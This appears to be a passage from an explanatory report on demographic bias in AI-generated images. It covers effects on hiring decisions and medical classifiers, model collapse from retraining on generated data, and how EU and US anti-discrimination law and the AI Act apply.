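This is a small change after one viewing. Repeated viewing could increase it, but the effect could also level off once a person comes to expect such pictures.

Alvero and colleagues measured decisions about real people by asking 570 US adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. All participants rated the same twelve real candidates, mixed in with eight other profiles. Those eight profiles showed photographs of real people, retouched versions of the same photographs, or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group. The written qualifications were the same in every group.

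| Other faces the participant saw | Real candidates advanced to an interview |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.4% |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% |
| AI-generated faces | 72.5% |

Participants who saw the AI-generated faces advanced the real candidates about five percentage points less often. They also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness. All three differences were statistically significant, though the first two only narrowly (p = 0.037 and 0.042).

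This experiment is the most direct evidence here that generated images can make a real person lose an opportunity, but it was a simulation with one job and unusually attractive AI faces, rated 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.99 for the real ones. The AI faces also differed from the photographs in polish and demographic make-up, so we can't tell which feature caused the drop. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether a group loses interviews because generators under-produce it. That would require varying the group's share of the pictures while keeping the faces equally attractive, then comparing how candidates from each group fare.

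### Skin tone and rare disease in medical images

In medicine, a missing feature can affect a diagnosis. Joerg and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated dermatologic images show deficient skin tone diversity and poor diagnostic accuracy*, asked four commercial image generators for pictures of 20 common skin conditions. Only about 10% of the 4,000 pictures showed dark skin, and only about 15% accurately showed the requested condition. The inaccuracy is the worse problem for teaching or training, since including more people with dark skin would not fix it.

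Generators built for medical use have done better. Ktena and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained diffusion models on tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They used them to generate extra examples of scarce conditions and patient groups, then trained diagnostic classifiers on real and generated images together. In these tests, accuracy improved for under-represented groups in all three areas, especially on images from sources the classifiers had not trained on, and the diagnostic gaps narrowed.

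Sagers and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*, found that generated pictures of skin disease improved classifiers when real ones were scarce. The benefit levelled off at about ten generated images for each real one, and adding real images helped much more.

A classifier's average accuracy can rise while the gap between groups widens. Suppose that a classifier finds 90% of cancers on light skin and 70% on dark skin, and that 90% of the cancers are on light skin. If adding generated training images raises these rates to 92% and 71%, the overall rate rises from 88% to 89.9%, but the gap widens from 20 points to 21. This could happen if the generator produces convincing tumours on light skin and vague ones on dark skin. A hospital should therefore test the classifier on real patients from each group separately.

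Generating images of rare diseases also puts patients' privacy at risk. Diffusion models tend to copy isolated training images, so a generator that seems to supply new examples of a very rare condition may be reproducing one patient's scan. The brain scans that Um and colleagues generated with minority guidance could also be copies of this kind.

### Training on generated images

Generated images end up on the web, where developers collect data for new models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output first lose the rare parts of the original distribution. Their output later narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

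Rare features disappear first even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose that each new model trains on M images drawn from the previous one. A feature with share b is missing from all of them with probability

(1 − b)^M

When a model trains on 1,000 images from the previous model's output, a feature that appears in 1% of that output is almost certain to survive. One that appears in 0.1% has a 37% chance of disappearing, and one that appears in 0.01% has a 90% chance. A feature that disappears can't return, because no later model has an example to learn from. A rare feature's share stays the same on average, because it becomes more common in the cases where it survives, but each round is another chance for it to be lost.

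In a training set of 100 million images, this kind of bad luck threatens only the rarest features. Social groups face a more serious danger from repeated, slight under-production. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the original training data, and each model trains only on the previous one's output and reduces the group's share by a tenth. The group's share falls to 1.7% in the tenth model's output and keeps falling toward zero with each later model.

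Keeping some of the original data stops this decline. If real images make up a fraction λ of every training set, and r is the proportion of the group's share that each model preserves, the share settles at

r·λ·b / (1 − r·(1 − λ))

With r = 0.9 and b = 5%, the results are:

| Real images in each training set | Group's long-run share of the output |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
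| All | 4.5% |

Experiments also show that real data help. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text while repeatedly retraining a language model, its performance declined much less. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the earlier data and added each model's output to it, which avoided collapse in tests on language, molecules and images. They also proved that, for a simple linear model trained this way, the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. Adding to the old data is closer to what happens on the web, where old photographs remain after new images appear, though generated images could still become a growing share of the total.

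*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2023) found that when models are repeatedly retrained on generated images, choosing samples for quality, as guidance does, can keep the images looking good for several rounds while their variety falls faster. Guidance can also change how often each group appears, so retraining on guided images could repeat that shift each round.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that training on model output over several generations reduced accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups, even when the first dataset was balanced. They reduced the unfairness by choosing training batches with a more representative mix of groups.

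Training on generated images doesn't always make bias worse. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced growing portions of two image collections with pictures from Stable Diffusion, then trained image-captioning models and models that match images to text. Bias rose on some tests and fell on others. They suggest that blurred faces in the generated pictures, or bias already present in the original collections, may explain why it didn't rise consistently. They studied only one round of replacement, so their result doesn't contradict the long-run findings.

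### European law when nobody has decided about a person

EU law protects people from discrimination on grounds of gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, although not in every area of life. As Hacker and colleagues explain, it distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, neither of which requires intent. An employer discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, for example by refusing to hire people of a certain ethnicity. A rule that looks neutral, such as requiring flawless German for a job that doesn't need it, can discriminate indirectly if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

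Discrimination law readily covers an AI system that sorts job applications, because the system affects identifiable applicants, but the law fits image generators poorly. If nine in ten of a chatbot's pictures of CEOs show white men, that alone doesn't deny anyone a job, service or promotion. A claimant would have to connect the pictures to a concrete disadvantage in an area the law covers, and Hacker and colleagues expect the connection will often be too weak.

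Under EU law, an employer can discriminate even if no applicant has been rejected. In the Feryn case of 2008, a company director had said publicly that the firm would not recruit "immigrants", and the EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination because it could discourage people from applying. From this case and a later one, Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions for a statement to count as discrimination. It must be public, have a real connection to an employer's recruitment policy, and decisively influence hiring, or at least appear to the affected group to do so.

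A general-purpose generator's pictures of CEOs usually don't meet the first two conditions because they don't express any employer's policy. A company that filled its job advertisements with generated pictures of young white men would come closer to meeting them, but pictures are still less explicit than a statement about whom the company will hire.

Another possible legal claim is harassment, which covers unwanted conduct that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment. Hacker and colleagues think that some demeaning output from a public chatbot could qualify, partly because the same system probably gives similar answers to other users. A set of ordinary portraits that under-represents a group would rarely be degrading enough.

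Claims about gender face a further obstacle, because the EU directive on equal treatment in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising. A company that sells an image generator could argue that its pictures fall under this exclusion, though claimants could reply that the generator itself is a service.

If a claim shows direct discrimination, the company can't necessarily defend itself by proving that its model copied the data faithfully. Hacker and colleagues argue that an unequal world is not a sufficient justification, because discrimination law is meant to stop past inequality from repeating itself. On this view, the company can be liable whether its model copied an imbalance or amplified it. They also argue that the developer and the business using the model should share liability, so that the injured person can claim full compensation from either.

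Passing a bias test doesn't settle whether a system is legally discriminatory. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) uses four case studies to show how a system can look unbiased enough to deploy under common tests and still discriminate in use. For instance, a generator could show each group equally often when prompted for "a doctor" but produce worse images of some groups for training a diagnostic tool.

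### Data duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses biased data directly, but its main duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, which would include some retraining loops.

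An ordinary image generator is not usually a high-risk system, but the duties for high-risk systems become relevant when someone uses its images to train one, such as a medical device or a program that ranks job applicants. The provider of that system then has to check whether the generated data left out or distorted a group.

These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Discrimination law already applies, so the delay doesn't make it lawful to use a biased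 hiring system in the meantime.

Checking for bias often requires sensitive information, such as a patient's ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The amended AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such information in exceptional cases, with safeguards, to detect and correct bias. One condition in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective for this purpose. This condition protects privacy, but a synthetic test set may lack the patients on whom a system fails, so a provider would need to compare it with real data before relying on it.

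The Act also requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Since 2 December 2026, this has also applied to generators that were on the market before August. If the marks survive editing and reposting, they could help developers limit how many generated images enter their next training set, but they don't change any group's share of the output.

### US policy on disparate impact

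The US counterpart of indirect discrimination is disparate impact. It lets people challenge a neutral practice because of its unequal effects, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. This matters for AI because a developer may not intend to discriminate or even know that a system works worse for some group.

The federal government has retreated from the disparate impact standard. In April 2025, President Trump ordered all agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, and on 10 December the Justice Department repealed parts of its rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program describes. The Department of Health and Human Services removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules on 24 July 2026, with immediate effect, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions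 from Title VI Regulations*.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact, so enforcement depended on the agencies. Now that the health department's disparate-impact rules are gone, a patient harmed at a federally funded hospital by a cancer detector that misses tumours on dark skin can no longer ask the department to enforce them. They may still have a claim for negligence or under another law.

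Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated its "effects test" for lending, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau holds that the credit law itself never allowed claims based on effects alone. Brad Lipton, a former senior official there, called the change an invitation to banks and technology firms to discriminate and said courts might reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*.

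Disparate impact remains part of federal employment law because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. HR Dive reports that the Justice Department now considers the employment agency's guidelines on it unconstitutional, partly because they may push employers toward race-based decisions to avoid lawsuits. Workers can still bring their own cases. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that the lending rule also leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged. Many states have their own disparate-impact laws, and Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives New Jersey as an example. The 2025 order told the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides these state laws.

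None of these laws gives a viewer an obvious legal claim over a lopsided set of pictures. A government that tried to prescribe the demographic mix of generated images would also face constitutional problems. *A Proxy-Based Method* notes that the Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and argues that if a public body made AI companies meet demographic targets, this could amount to compelled speech. The paper therefore proposes that public institutions compare a generator's output with census figures before buying the generator, and decide for themselves what counts as fair. Courts have not ruled on such audits of image generators, but they have long accepted tests that classify people by race to detect discrimination in housing and employment.
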